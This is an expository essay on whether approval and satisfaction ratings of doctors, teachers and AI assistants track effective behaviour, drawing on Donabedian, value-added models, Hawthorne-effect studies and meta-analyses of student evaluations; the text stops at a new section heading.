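# Do Approval and Satisfaction Ratings Track the Behaviour They Are Meant to Reward?

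## What does it mean for a rating to track behaviour?

An approval or satisfaction rating is a judgement of how good a person, a service or an answer was, usually given by someone who dealt with the person or used the service or answer, and sometimes by a relative. Students rate their lecturers near the end of a course, patients fill in a questionnaire after a hospital stay, parents review nurseries, and users of AI assistants click thumbs up or thumbs down under an answer. Universities then weigh these ratings in promotions, Medicare (the US public insurer for older people) bases part of its hospital payments on a patient survey, and AI companies train their models to produce answers that people rate highly. These uses mostly assume that high ratings go to the behaviour that produces the intended result, such as learning, recovery, a child's development or a correct answer.

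Suppose two doctors work in the same clinic. One sits down, asks after the family and never glances at the clock. The other is brisk, but takes a full history, checks the patient's current medicines and orders the test that catches an illness early. Patients give the friendly doctor 9 out of 10 and the thorough doctor 7, but the thorough doctor's patients recover more often. The rating is the score, the behaviour is what each doctor does during the appointment, and the outcome is whether the patients recover.

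A rating tracks a behaviour if it rises when the behaviour improves and all else stays the same. The two scores do not show whether the ratings track thoroughness. Perhaps patients noticed the thoroughness and liked it, but liked the friendliness more. In that case, a doctor who became more thorough would get a higher rating. If patients missed the thoroughness, the extra work would not raise the rating. The 7 is compatible with either possibility, and the thorough doctor's better recovery rate does not settle which is true.

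### Structure, process and outcome

The usual terms for these distinctions come from medicine. In *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care* (1966, reprinted 2005), Avedis Donabedian distinguished three ways to assess the quality of care: by structure, process or outcome. Structure is the setting, including equipment, staff qualifications, and how a hospital organises and finances its work. Process is what practitioners do, from taking a history to justifying a diagnosis. Outcome is the result, such as recovery, restored function or survival. The paper became its journal's most cited, and Berwick and Fox (2016), in an essay of the same title, put the count at 5,784 citations through 2015.

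Donabedian called outcomes the "ultimate validators" of care but was still wary of them. Causes other than care affect them, some take decades to appear, and a death rate does not show which part of the care went wrong. Process is quicker to observe and closer to what a doctor controls, but accepted practice is only good practice if it works, and that can depend on the patient. He cited McDermott and colleagues, who showed that fixing a congenitally dislocated hip in a given position, a standard treatment, could cripple Navajo patients, who spent much of their time sitting on the floor or in the saddle. In *Commentary on Some Studies of the Quality of Care*, Donabedian (1987) concluded more generally that either process or outcome can serve as a measure of quality if, and only if, the two are causally linked.

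Donabedian wrote about doctors, but his division into structure, process and outcome largely applies outside medicine too. In teaching, structure covers class size and the teacher's training, process covers explaining, questioning and marking, and outcome is what the students can do afterwards. For an AI assistant, structure is the model and the tools it can use. Process is whether it looks up a source, runs the code it has written or asks for a missing detail, and outcome is whether the program works or the user's decision turns out well. Process and outcome are the hardest to separate. A correct answer completes the assistant's task but is only a means to the user's goal, much as a good exam result completes one course and is a step towards the next. Donabedian met the same difficulty and described care as a chain in which each event is the goal of the one before it and a condition for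 the one after.

A rating has no fixed place in this scheme. Donabedian, in *Quality Assurance in Our Health Care System* (1986), counted patients' satisfaction both as an outcome of care and as a judgement of its quality. Both are reasonable, but problems arise when someone reports a rise in satisfaction as an outcome and a reader takes it as a judgement of the treatment's quality.

### Three links

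The link from behaviour to outcome concerns whether the behaviour works, for example whether penicillin promotes recovery in certain types of pneumonia. Clinicians can settle that without asking patients for their opinions. If they found that penicillin works, they would still not know whether patients think any better of the doctors who prescribe it.

A rating tracks a behaviour if raters respond to that behaviour. To test this, a researcher could film one doctor conducting two consultations, identical except that one includes a full medical history, and show them to different groups of patients. Higher ratings for the consultation with the full history would show that the ratings track history-taking, but not that it improves patients' health, since patients may value it even if it has no medical benefit.

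The link between rating and outcome concerns whether highly rated providers get better results. *What Is Patient Experience?*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, lists several findings of this sort, including an association between better patient experience and lower hospital mortality after a heart attack. Such a finding may help a patient choose a hospital, but it does not identify the behaviour that kept people alive or show that patients noticed it. The outcome can also influence the rating when patients already know the result, since those who have recovered may be grateful.

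To show that ratings reward effective behaviour, one needs evidence that a behaviour improves outcomes and that the same behaviour raises ratings. Donabedian insisted that each link in a causal chain needs its own validation, and that inferences weaken as the distance between two events grows. Agreement among raters cannot replace this evidence. He described a study in which Georgopoulos and Mann collected opinions of community hospitals from managers, clinicians and well-informed local people. The opinions agreed well enough to rank the hospitals with apparently satisfactory reliability, and 89 per cent of responses rated the care very good, excellent or outstanding, but there was little evidence connecting these opinions to anything else.

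Nor can one get the missing link by arithmetic. Suppose that thoroughness correlates at 0.3 with ratings and at 0.5 with recovery. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship.) It is tempting to conclude that ratings and recovery must correlate positively too. They need not. For any three variables the correlations satisfy

r₁₂² + r₂₃² + r₁₃² ≤ 1 + 2 r₁₂ r₂₃ r₁₃

and with 0.3 and 0.5 filled in, the remaining correlation can lie anywhere from about −0.68 to 0.98. Significance's *Correlation and causation explained* gives this inequality with a small example from baseball, which Langford, Schwertman and Owens took from the New York Yankees' 2000 season. Among regular batters, triples correlated with base hits at 0.526 and base hits with home runs at 0.293, yet triples and home runs correlated at −0.096. (Dropping one unusual player turns the last figure into 0.067,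 so nobody should build a theory of batting on it.)

Two strong correlations do guarantee that the third is positive. If the two are equal, each must exceed about 0.71, which would be remarkably high in ratings research. Below that, *When is correlation transitive?* suggests that someone who knows nothing else about the three variables can expect the third correlation to be the product of the other two, which here is 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.15. The rule no longer applies once we know something about what drives the ratings, as we usually do.

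### Thoroughness and friendliness in numbers

Let B stand for a doctor's thoroughness and H for friendliness. Standardise both, so that across doctors each has an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. Now suppose that

rating = 0.3B + 0.9H + noise (variance 0.10)

outcome = 0.5B + noise (variance 0.75)

where the noise is unrelated to everything else. Raters notice thoroughness, but friendliness moves them three times as much. Only thoroughness helps the patient.

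If thorough doctors are no friendlier than others, the rating and the outcome each have a variance of one and share only B. Their correlation is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, which matches the product rule.

Suppose instead that B and H correlate at 0.5, perhaps because conscientious people tend to be both thorough and friendly. Friendliness now partly predicts thoroughness. The covariance of rating and outcome becomes 0.5 × (0.3 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.375. The variance of the rating grows to 1.27 because its two components are now correlated, and dividing 0.375 by the square root of 1.27 gives about 0.33. The correlation between rating and outcome has more than doubled, though raters attend to the same things with the same weights as before.

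The correlation between ratings and outcomes can also disappear. If friendly doctors are somewhat less thorough than average, with B and H correlating at −1/3, the two contributions cancel and the rating is uncorrelated with the outcome, even though any doctor who became more thorough would still get a higher rating. Conversely, if the 0.3B term is removed, so that patients do not respond to thoroughness at all, the rating still correlates with outcomes as long as friendly doctors tend to be thorough.

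| Correlation between thoroughness and friendliness | Rating–outcome correlation when raters respond to thoroughness (weight 0.3) | Rating–outcome correlation when raters ignore thoroughness (weight 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| −1/3 | 0 | −0.16 |

Ratings that ignore thoroughness can predict outcomes better (0.24) than ratings that reward it (0.15) if the doctors in the two samples differ. Researchers therefore cannot tell from the correlation between ratings and results alone which kind of rater produced it, and they need statistical corrections and study designs that separate the two.

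How much this matters depends on what the rating is used for. A patient choosing a doctor wants to predict thoroughness, and a rating with a correlation of 0.33 does that better than one with a correlation of 0.15, whatever the reason for the correlation. An employer who pays doctors for their ratings wants to change what they do, so the weights matter. A doctor in this example raises their rating three times as much by becoming one standard deviation friendlier as by becoming one standard deviation more thorough. If doctors respond by working only on their manner, friendliness stops being a sign of thoroughness, and the correlation between ratings and thoroughness shrinks.

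The example makes the strong assumption that friendliness does nothing for the patient's health. AHRQ reports that good communication is associated with better adherence to medical advice, and patients may well tell a kind doctor things they would not tell a brusque one. To the extent that friendliness improves care in these ways, it is itself effective behaviour, and some of the 0.9 is deserved.

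### Satisfaction and experience

*Routine patient surveys* distinguishes three kinds of question that a hospital might ask a patient about an operation. The first is about what happened, such as whether the surgeon explained the risks, and the answer is an experience report. The second is whether the patient received enough information to decide, which depends partly on what the patient thinks was needed. The third is whether the patient was happy with the information, which is a question about satisfaction.

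Satisfaction depends partly on expectations. In AHRQ's *How CAHPS Surveys Measure Patient Experience*, Susan Edgman-Levitan, who helps lead one of the research teams behind these standard US patient surveys, points out that two people can receive identical care and rate it differently because they expected different things. *Patient- and person-reports on healthcare* states that the lower the expectation, the higher the satisfaction. If that always held, a hospital could raise its scores by lowering patients' expectations. But experiences matter too. *Patient Satisfaction Measurement* (Aletras, Chatzopoulos and colleagues, 2025) cites Norwegian survey data in which met expectations and reported experiences were the strongest predictors of overall satisfaction.

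Researchers disagree about what satisfaction is. For Donabedian, it included a judgement of the care. The review *A move toward patient dissatisfaction?* (2026) finds no clear definition in the literature and treats satisfaction as an internal response to a service, distinct from an evaluation of its particular features. On that view, patients do not intend a satisfaction score as a verdict on their treatment, so we should not expect it to be an accurate one.

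Rewording a satisfaction question does not by itself make it a question about experience. A survey can ask patients whether they agree that the nurse explained things clearly, or how often the nurse explained things in a way they could understand. The frequency version sounds more factual, but patients still have to judge what counted as understandable. Aletras and colleagues tested the effect of answer format at a Greek university hospital in early 2025, randomly assigning 200 patients to agree-or-disagree statements and another 200 to questions with answers fitted to each item. The fitted answers produced somewhat higher scores for nursing and overall satisfaction, the agreement format produced higher scores for the organisation of care, and the differences were generally small. Both questionnaires contained evaluative items (one asked patients to place the nurses between very polite and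 very rude), so the trial tests only the effect of format, not the difference between saying how much patients liked their care and reporting what happened.

Experience reports have a more definite use. AHRQ reproduces a comment from a parent whose son left hospital with a medicine even though his record listed an allergy to it. The hospital could not have learned that from a score of 4 out of 10. But an accurate report still describes only the process of care. A patient can be right that the doctor explained every risk, but the explanation may have had no effect on survival.

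### When approval is part of the goal

Friendliness is part of good care, although it has so far appeared here mainly as a distraction from medical treatment. Donabedian defined good care as care that improves health and well-being in circumstances that please its recipients and that society approves. His components of quality were technical management, the relationship between patient and practitioner, the amenities, and the ethical principles that govern care. The World Health Organization, as Aletras and colleagues summarise its position, likewise expects health systems to respect people's dignity, autonomy and confidentiality whether or not doing so improves their health. A dying patient who spends the last week with pain relief, good company and a clean bed has benefited from care, even though it did not stop the illness.

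The recipient's view has special authority for these goods. Donabedian held that patients' preferences, within what society accepts, should matter most in defining good personal treatment and good amenities, but he observed that patients often cannot assess technical quality. Similarly, a student is better able to judge whether a lecturer treated the class with respect than whether the proof on the board was valid. A bedtime story from an AI assistant may only need to please the child, but an answer about which of two medicines is safe to combine with alcohol needs to be correct, however pleased the user is with it.

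The same behaviour can often be valued either for itself or for its results. Donabedian imagines doctors who differ in how authoritarian or permissive they are with patients. A society might prefer permissive doctors simply because it values that way of treating people. Or it might prefer whichever manner gets patients to follow advice, in which case someone must also show that following the advice improves their health. Approval of the doctor's manner bears directly on the goal in the first case, but in the second it stands in for a result that has to be checked. In the numerical example, a weight of 0.9 on friendliness is therefore a distortion if the purpose is recovery, but close to correct if the purpose is comfort.

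Even where approval is the goal, a rating can fail to measure it. A patient who expects rough treatment may say she is satisfied with it, and one who depends on the staff may not complain. *When Personalization Does Not Change Care* (Berikkhanov, Akulov and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which patients described deferring to doctors and fearing that staff would label them difficult. It concludes that silence alone cannot establish that a patient consents or has no unmet concerns.

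### Who does the rating

The person who rates a service is not always the person who received it. *Patient- and person-reports on healthcare* distinguishes between asking the patient, asking someone else to answer as the patient's proxy, and asking relatives how satisfied they are themselves. A son who answers for his mother has to guess at her view. If he gives his own view instead, his answer may be accurate, but it measures his satisfaction rather than hers.

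Parents have to rate child care on their children's behalf, because a two-year-old cannot fill in a questionnaire, but they are at work for most of the day. A company that buys an AI assistant for its staff is in a similar position if the manager who approves the renewal seldom uses it. Buyers and relatives also receive a service themselves, and may rate that. For example, a care-home resident's daughter may be pleased because the manager returns her calls promptly. That is good behaviour towards her, but it is not evidence that anyone helped her mother drink enough water.

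## How do studies measure ratings, behaviour and outcomes separately?

A university or hospital can easily collect ratings by handing out a form. To learn whether those ratings track behaviour or outcomes, researchers also need a record of the behaviour or outcome that does not depend on the raters' impressions, and a fair way to compare teachers or doctors who serve different people.

### Many sections, one exam

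A large first-year course often runs in parallel sections, each with its own lecturer but the same syllabus and final exam. Researchers correlate the sections' average ratings with their average exam scores. This design prevents a lecturer from looking better because of an easier syllabus or exam, or because of generous marking if lecturers do not mark their own students' papers.

The students in each section may still differ. If the keenest students pick the lecturer with the best reputation, that section will do well whoever teaches it, so the better studies adjust for earlier marks or ability. Sample sizes are also small because each section counts as one data point, so a course with 500 students in five sections supplies only five. If ratings and learning were unrelated, one in twenty studies of that size would still produce a correlation above 0.88 or below −0.88. With 30 sections, those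 limits shrink to 0.36 and −0.36. *Conflict of interest explains the size of student evaluation of teaching* lists two studies that Bendig published in 1953, each with five sections, with correlations of 0.89 and −0.80. It also lists Beleche's 2012 study, which had 82 sections and a correlation of 0.21.

A common exam also measures only the material it covers. A lecturer who drills students on likely questions can raise their scores without preparing them much better for the next course.

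### Value-added

Value-added models compare teachers whose students differ. In the simplest form,

result = student characteristics + teacher effect + error

Warnick, Light and Yim (2025), in *Instructor Value-Added in Post-Secondary Education*, estimate a version of this model for universities that accounts for classmates, course and term. They predict each student's result from these characteristics, subtract the prediction from the actual result, and average the remainder for each teacher. They fit the prediction using only differences among students of the same teacher. Otherwise, if well-prepared students tended to get good teachers, they would attribute some of the teachers' effect to the students' preparation.

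The leftover average still contains luck. Suppose a teacher's 50 students score 0.20 above prediction, in standard deviations of the exam score. Suppose also that true teacher effects have a variance of 0.01 and that individual students' unexplained results have a variance of 0.8. The luck in an average of 50 students then has a variance of 0.8 / 50 = 0.016, which is larger than the variance among the teachers. The best estimate of this teacher's effect is

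0.20 × 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.016) = 0.20 × 0.385 ≈ 0.08

Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage. A true effect of 0.20 would put the teacher two standard deviations above average, so it is more likely that the teacher is fairly good and had a lucky class. The raw figure is more reliable when it is based on more students.

| Students | Share of the raw effect kept | Estimate from a raw effect of 0.20 |
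|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| 200 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| 800 | 0.91 | 0.18 |

The figures in the table hold only if each student's luck is independent. If builders drill outside the exam hall, the whole class does worse, and averaging over several years of classes would reduce that error, but a bigger class would not.

Shrinkage does not correct for students choosing their own teachers. Warnick and colleagues give the example of organic chemistry, which future doctors take because medical schools require it and future chemists take because they need the chemistry. If the two groups prefer different lecturers and the outcome is later earnings, the lecturer preferred by future doctors will seem more effective because doctors earn more.

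The forecast-bias test checks for this. Researchers estimate teacher effects from one set of students and use them to predict the results of another set, whose allocation to teachers did not depend on unmeasured differences between students:

new students' adjusted result = α × estimated teacher effect + error

If α is 1, a teacher who is predicted to add 0.10 adds 0.10 on average. The bias is 1 − α. In 2018, Purdue University in Indiana began to allocate places from students' ranked lists of courses, with ties broken at random. Students with nearly identical lists could end up with different teachers by chance, which allowed a good test of the predictions. Warnick and colleagues took estimates from the years before the policy, made with the usual controls (earlier grades, entrance-exam scores and background), and found an α of 0.33, meaning that about two-thirds of the predicted differences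 between teachers did not appear. When they compared only students who had previously taken similar courses, α rose to between 0.70 and 0.90 across their tests.

Most universities have no such lottery, but studies can use sabbaticals instead. If a teacher with high value-added goes on leave and a weaker one takes over, results in the course should drop by the predicted amount.

The test needs shrunken estimates. Raw estimates based on 50 students each would give an α of about 0.38 even under perfect random assignment, because most of their variation is luck. An α of 1 shows only that the predictions are right on average, so some teachers may still get too much credit and others too little.

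Randomly assigning students to teachers from the start avoids most of the selection problem. Carrell and West, whom Warnick and colleagues cite, used this method at the US Air Force Academy and also followed students into later courses, where drilling from the earlier course helps less. But comparing ratings with even a perfect estimate of value-added would not show which behaviour students reward, the same problem as with the thorough and friendly doctors. To study that, researchers have to record the teaching itself.

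### Trained observers

In classrooms, observers often use the Classroom Assessment Scoring System (CLASS) or, in preschools, the Early Childhood Environment Rating Scale (ECERS). A CLASS observer watches, typically for about 20 minutes, then scores the teacher from 1 to 7 on matters such as sensitivity to the children and quality of feedback, and repeats the cycle. ECERS also runs from 1 to 7 but covers the whole setting, including furniture, hygiene and daily routines as well as how staff talk with children. The observers are not parents of children in the class. They score against written descriptions and train until they agree closely with experienced scorers, so every classroom is judged by the same standard.

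A separate study is needed to find out whether children learn more in high-scoring classrooms, and one morning of observation is a small sample of a year. People may also behave differently when they are being observed. Researchers call this the Hawthorne effect, after a factory near Chicago where productivity seemed to rise whenever researchers changed the lighting.

Being observed can change behaviour substantially. Gokul and a co-author, reviewing health studies for a World Bank blog, describe one in which doctors prescribed antibiotics, which do not work against viruses, for 17 per cent of viral respiratory infections while researchers watched. The same doctors' records showed a rate of 46 per cent for unobserved patients over the same period. Longer observation may help. Education researchers told the reviewers that teachers return to normal within a day or so of a camera's arrival,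 but the review cites no study of this.

Observation can also distort comparisons, because some people have more room to improve than others. In *Using the Hawthorne Effect to Examine the Gap*, Leonard and Masatu (2008) studied clinicians in the Arusha region of Tanzania, many of whom had less training than a fully qualified physician. Those in public clinics did considerably more for their patients when an observer arrived, while those elsewhere, who already did more, changed much less. An observer who left after a few consultations would have underestimated the usual gap between the two groups.

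### Standardised patients

A standardised patient is a healthy person who visits a doctor and acts out a rehearsed illness. Kwan, Daniels and colleagues (2019) describe the usual method in *Use of standardised patients for healthcare quality research*. Researchers recruit local people, who present the same case to many providers without revealing their role. After each visit, the standardised patient reports what the doctor asked, examined and prescribed. A doctor who does not suspect the visit has no reason to behave differently from usual.

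The researcher also knows the correct diagnosis, which is rarely the case with real patients. *Simulated patients and their reality* explains that if a doctor misdiagnoses a real patient, researchers who read the file cannot compare the care the patient received with the care he needed. Suppose a man with tuberculosis leaves with a diagnosis of bronchitis and a course of antibiotics. His record is consistent, and he may be satisfied. Testing the doctor's knowledge would not expose the error either, since doctors often don't apply everything they know.

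*Lessons on the quality of tuberculosis diagnosis from standardized patients* (Daniels, Kwan and colleagues, 2019) combines data from 3,086 visits by actors posing as patients in India, China, South Africa and Kenya. The actors followed scripts for tuberculosis, so a provider who treated something else was wrong, whatever the notes recorded.

*The know-do gap in quality of health for chronic non-communicable diseases* covers 97 diabetes visits in rural China. Providers carried out an average of about 5 of the 29 recommended questions and examinations. Of the 92 who offered a diagnosis, 80 per cent named diabetes, and of the 94 who offered a treatment plan, 34 per cent gave a correct one. A patient survey could have accurately recorded that nearly all the providers gave a diagnosis and a plan. The medical record could also have contained both without showing that the provider had skipped about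 two dozen of the recommended questions and examinations.

The method suits only some illnesses, because an actor can describe thirst and tiredness but cannot produce a broken leg. It usually covers the first visit but not the follow-up. It cannot measure outcomes, because the actor was never ill. An actor who knows the correct treatment also cannot rate the visit as an ordinary patient would. To compare ratings with this measure of care, researchers therefore have to survey the doctor's real patients, whose illnesses and expectations differ from the actor's.

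### Linking ratings to records

Most large hospital studies link survey answers to medical records, and universities can link course ratings to transcripts. This gives researchers outcomes for thousands of people at modest cost. However, they must adjust for age, diagnosis or earlier marks, and they can adjust only for factors the records include. *Quality of care* warns that in poorer countries records are often missing or inconsistent.

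Records are most useful when they include a starting point. Covinsky, Rosenthal and colleagues (1998), in *The Relation Between Health Status Changes and Patient Satisfaction*, followed 445 hospital patients aged 70 or over and compared their satisfaction with the change in their health between admission and discharge. Using health at discharge alone would have favoured a hospital whose patients arrived in good health. Changes in health also need careful interpretation, because people tend to enter hospital when they are at their worst, and many would have improved anyway.

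An entry in a record can also be ambiguous. A clinic may order few laboratory tests because it is careless, or many because it is selling tests that patients do not need. Leonard and Masatu found that doctors in several organisations ordered more tests when an observer had just arrived, as expected of people on their best behaviour, but doctors in one organisation ordered fewer. The research team's own doctors had repeatedly worried that patients' symptoms did not justify that organisation's tests. The head of one of its facilities later explained that it had asked doctors to test more, to look for undetected conditions. Measuring thoroughness by the number of tests would have rewarded the organisation for tests that patients may not have needed.

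### Leonard's experiment in Tanzania

To test directly whether ratings track a behaviour, researchers have to change the behaviour and see whether the ratings change. Leonard (2008), in *Is patient satisfaction sensitive to changes in the quality of care?*, did this using the Hawthorne effect. Doctors worked harder when an observer arrived, and Leonard examined whether their patients noticed.

A doctor from the research team sat in on ordinary consultations without giving feedback. Outside, interviewers asked patients what their doctor had done, using a checklist based on Tanzanian protocol. The checklist covered the doctor's questions about the illness, such as how long it had lasted, and physical examinations, such as listening to the chest. The interviewers also asked patients how satisfied they were. They started before the observer arrived, so the interviews also covered the doctors'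 normal work. Leonard and Masatu describe 320 of these interviews, from 11 facilities in 2005. In 211 of them, the patient had seen one of the 12 doctors the team observed. The other patients had seen colleagues the team never observed.

*Outpatient process quality evaluation and the Hawthorne Effect* (Leonard and Masatu, 2006) found that doctors' quality, as patients reported it, was steady before the team came and rose by 13 percentage points when it arrived. Quality then declined, and began to look normal again between the tenth and fifteenth consultations. Colleagues without an observer showed no significant change, so the rise is unlikely to have come from the clinics receiving different patients after the team arrived.

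The same doctor thus gave some patients more care than others for a reason unrelated to the patients. Economists call such an outside influence an instrument. Leonard found that patients were more likely to be very satisfied when this influence had raised the quality of their care. Healthcare Economist's *Using the Hawthorne Effect to Explain Patient Satisfaction and Quality* (2008) quotes the size of the effect. A 1 per cent increase in adherence to the protocol went with an increase of about 0.40 per cent in the chance that a patient called the consultation "very good". On average, adherence was about 53 per cent and the chance of a "very good" rating was about 12 per cent.

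The size of the increase depends on what "per cent" means there. A doctor who goes from 53 to 63 per cent adherence would raise the share of "very good" answers from 12 to about 12.9 per cent if both figures are proportional changes, or to 16 per cent if they are percentage points. Patients respond to better care on either reading, but a clinic would need a very large survey to detect the smaller increase.

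The conclusion holds only if the observer affected satisfaction through the care alone. Patients might instead have been flattered to have two doctors in the room, but the fading of the effect helps to rule this out. Each patient was meeting the observer for the first time, so the twelfth should have been as flattered as the first, whereas the doctor's effort had declined by then. A change in manner is harder to rule out, because a doctor who wants to impress a colleague may become kinder as well as more thorough, and both changes may fade together.

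Some items on the checklist mattered more than others. Leonard and Masatu also tested 103 doctors on six acted cases, and the doctors knew they were being tested. Those who did more of the recommended physical examinations were more likely to reach the correct diagnosis, but asking more of the recommended questions made no detectable difference. The main study is good evidence that patients notice when a doctor tries harder, but it doesn't show which part of the effort they notice. If they were pleased mostly by the extra questions, their approval rewarded the less useful part of the extra work.

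Das and Sohnesen (2006), in *Patient satisfaction, doctor effort, and interview location*, observed 2,271 consultations with 292 doctors in Paraguay and measured effort by the time spent, the questions asked and the examinations performed. Doctors who made more effort had more satisfied patients, but most of the relationship disappeared once the researchers allowed for fixed differences between doctors. The World Bank's *Pitfalls of Patient Satisfaction Surveys and How to Avoid Them* summarises the study as finding that, among patients of the same doctor, those who received more effort were no more satisfied. Perhaps hard-working doctors also have other qualities that patients like, such as a sunny personality.

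The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Both compare consultations by the same doctor, but in Paraguay effort varied for ordinary reasons, and consultations often run long because the patient has a worrying illness. These patients may leave unhappy however well the doctor treats them, which could hide a real effect of effort on satisfaction. In Tanzania, effort varied because of the observer, so Leonard's design is the better test of whether patients respond to effort, although it covers far fewer doctors.

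### Why a correlation can come out wrong

Random error in either measure weakens a correlation. The reliability of a measure is the share of its variation that reflects real differences, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the errors are independent,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first measure × reliability of second)

If the true correlation between ratings and learning is 0.5 and the measures have reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, the observed correlation will be about 0.5 × √0.40 = 0.32. The shrinkage factor for raw value-added is its reliability. With 50 students per teacher, that is 0.385 instead of 0.5, and the observed correlation falls to 0.28. Researchers can divide 0.32 by 0.63 to recover the true correlation of 0.5, but if they underestimate the reliability, the corrected correlation will be too high. A weak observed correlation may therefore come from a short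 exam or a small class as easily as from indifferent raters.

Ratings can also bunch at the top of the scale, which leaves a clinic little room to show improvement. In one Nigerian study described by the World Bank, interviewers read patients 20 positive statements about their visit, and at least 90 per cent agreed with every one, even where medicines had run out or the electricity was off. The wording caused part of the bunching. When researchers in another Nigerian study replaced positive statements with negative ones ("The health facility is dirty"), average satisfaction fell from 95 to 88 per cent. In Paraguay, patients interviewed at home some days later were much less satisfied than those interviewed at the clinic. Leonard's measure had more room to rise, because only about 12 per cent of patients called their consultation "very good".

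Case mix can raise or lower a correlation. A specialist who takes the hardest cases may be thorough but have anxious patients and a high death rate, and so score badly on both ratings and outcomes. The project proposal *Measuring the Link between Medical Effort and Patient Outcomes* describes the same problem in Tanzania, where the quality of care varies with the patient and the illness, making it hard to attribute good or bad results to the doctor. It proposes using the Hawthorne effect again, this time to see whether the extra effort improves patients' health.

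Raters sometimes influence the behaviour they rate. A doctor may spend longer with a cheerful patient who would have given a high score anyway, and a lecturer may prepare better for a class that laughs at their jokes. Collecting ratings before final grades prevents students from reacting to those grades, but they usually know their marks so far. Leonard's design avoids the problem of the cheerful patient because patients' moods did not cause the observer to arrive.

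Ratings and reports of behaviour can also share errors when the same person supplies both. A patient who liked the doctor may rate him highly and also remember a chest examination that never took place. Correcting for unreliability makes this problem worse, because the formula assumes that the errors are unrelated. Leonard and Masatu compared patients' recollections with observers' checklists, and Gokul reports agreement on about 70 per cent of items. That is enough to show a jump of 13 points but does not rule out a halo effect. One remedy is to take ratings from half of a doctor's patients and reports of behaviour from the other half. Value-added studies need the same precaution, because an able and cheerful class can raise both its teacher's rating and its results in the same term. Warnick and colleagues leave out the current term's students when they estimate a teacher's effect for certain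 tests.

A correlation between hospitals need not hold between patients. For example, two hospitals might treat 100 patients each. At the first, 80 patients are satisfied and 90 recover. At the second, 60 are satisfied and 80 recover. The hospital with more satisfied patients has more recoveries, but satisfaction could still be unrelated to recovery within each hospital. This would be the case if 72 of the 80 satisfied patients and 18 of the 20 dissatisfied patients recovered at the first hospital, which is 90 per cent of each group, and 48 of the 60 satisfied patients and 32 of the 40 dissatisfied patients recovered at the second, which is 80 per cent of each group.

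## Do students give higher ratings to teachers they learn more from?

For decades, the usual answer was yes. In 1981 Peter Cohen pooled 68 comparisons from 41 publications, each covering parallel sections of one university course, and found an average correlation of 0.43 between a section's rating of its instructor and its results. He concluded that students "do a pretty good job of distinguishing among teachers" by how much they had learned, and handbooks for new lecturers repeated this as established fact. *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness* (Uttl, White and Wong Gonzalez, 2017) re-examined the same kind of study and found a correlation of about zero.

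### How 0.43 became almost zero

Cohen gave every comparison the same weight, although more than a third of them had ten or fewer sections and some had only five. The standard remedy is to weight each comparison by its precision. In the simplest version, the weight is the number of sections minus three, so a comparison with five sections gets a weight of 2 and one with 190 gets a weight of 187.

Small studies are also prone to publication bias, because journals prefer statistically significant results and a small study needs a very large correlation to reach significance. A correlation of 0.20 is enough in a study of 100 sections, but a study of ten needs 0.63. Suppose the true correlation is 0.1 and fifty researchers each examine ten sections. Most of their results will lie somewhere between −0.55 and 0.7, and about two of the fifty will exceed 0.63 by chance. If journals publish only those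 two, the average published correlation will be above 0.63, and a meta-analysis that pools the published studies will report the same inflated figure.

The usual symptom is that small studies show larger correlations than large ones. Cohen's reviewers had worried about this, but he found no significant relationship between the number of sections and the size of the correlation, and he did not publish the number of sections in each study. Uttl and colleagues used his doctoral dissertation and the original articles to fill in the numbers, and found that the smaller studies did show larger correlations. Weighting the studies reduced the average correlation to 0.38. Including only studies with at least 30 sections gave 0.27, as did a method that uses the trend across study sizes to estimate the result of an infinitely precise study.

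A correlation of 0.27 is still well above zero, so Cohen's data do not support the claim that ratings and learning are unrelated. The rest of the fall in the correlation came from newer studies and from adjustments for students' prior ability. Uttl and colleagues searched the literature up to January 2016 and found 97 comparisons in 51 articles, and 34 of the comparisons adjusted for students' prior knowledge or ability. The adjustment matters because universities had rarely assigned students to sections at random.

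| Studies | Weighted average correlation | After correction for small-study effects |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's data | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| All 97 comparisons | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| The 34 that adjusted for prior ability | 0.16 | −0.06 |

The 95 per cent confidence interval for the last figure runs from −0.17 to 0.07.

The correction is least certain in the bottom row. The standard test for small-study effects was not significant for those 34 comparisons, but became significant when Uttl and colleagues removed two extreme negative results. Using only the adjusted studies with at least 30 sections gives a correlation of 0.08 instead of −0.06. A few large studies also strongly influence the estimate. Of the four largest that adjusted for ability, three come from one 2007 paper by Weinberg and Hashimoto on economics courses, with correlations of 0.04, −0.26 and −0.09. The fourth, by Beleche and colleagues,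 found 0.21. These results are compatible with a weak positive correlation, but not with one of 0.43.

Ratings on more specific questions did not track achievement any better. In 1989 Kenneth Feldman reanalysed Cohen's studies for 31 separate aspects of teaching and reported correlations with achievement of 0.57 for preparation and organisation and 0.56 for clarity. After correction for small-study effects, these fell to 0.05 and 0.11, neither distinguishable from zero.

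### Who ran the studies

Some of the researchers had reasons to hope for a high correlation. *Conflict of interest explains the size of student evaluation of teaching*, a follow-up by Uttl and two co-authors, grouped the same 97 comparisons by their authors' interests. The average correlation was 0.57 where an author worked for or owned a company that sold rating questionnaires, 0.33 where an author held an administrative post, such as dean or head of department, 0.25 where an author worked in a university unit that evaluates teaching, and 0.06 where the team identified no conflict.

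Publication bias could have produced much of this difference even if every researcher was honest, so the difference is not proof that the companies manipulated their results. The 15 comparisons in the company group come from only three research teams, average 11 sections each, and all date from before 1981. Studies from before 1981 averaged 0.31, while later studies, which were also larger, averaged 0.06. Because conflicts of interest went together with early dates and small samples, we cannot tell from these data how much each contributed. Still, the follow-up shows that the most encouraging evidence came disproportionately from people with a stake in it, who seldom disclosed that stake in their articles.

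Defenders of ratings relied heavily on the multisection studies. Herbert Marsh, who developed a widely used questionnaire and founded a company to distribute it, wrote in 2007 that these studies supported the validity of ratings perhaps more than any other area of research. Defenders have a better argument that does not depend on Cohen's average. A single section's exam results may be such a weak measure of its teacher that even ratings that measured teaching very well would barely correlate with them. Data from the US Air Force Academy can be used to check this.

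### Calculus at the Air Force Academy

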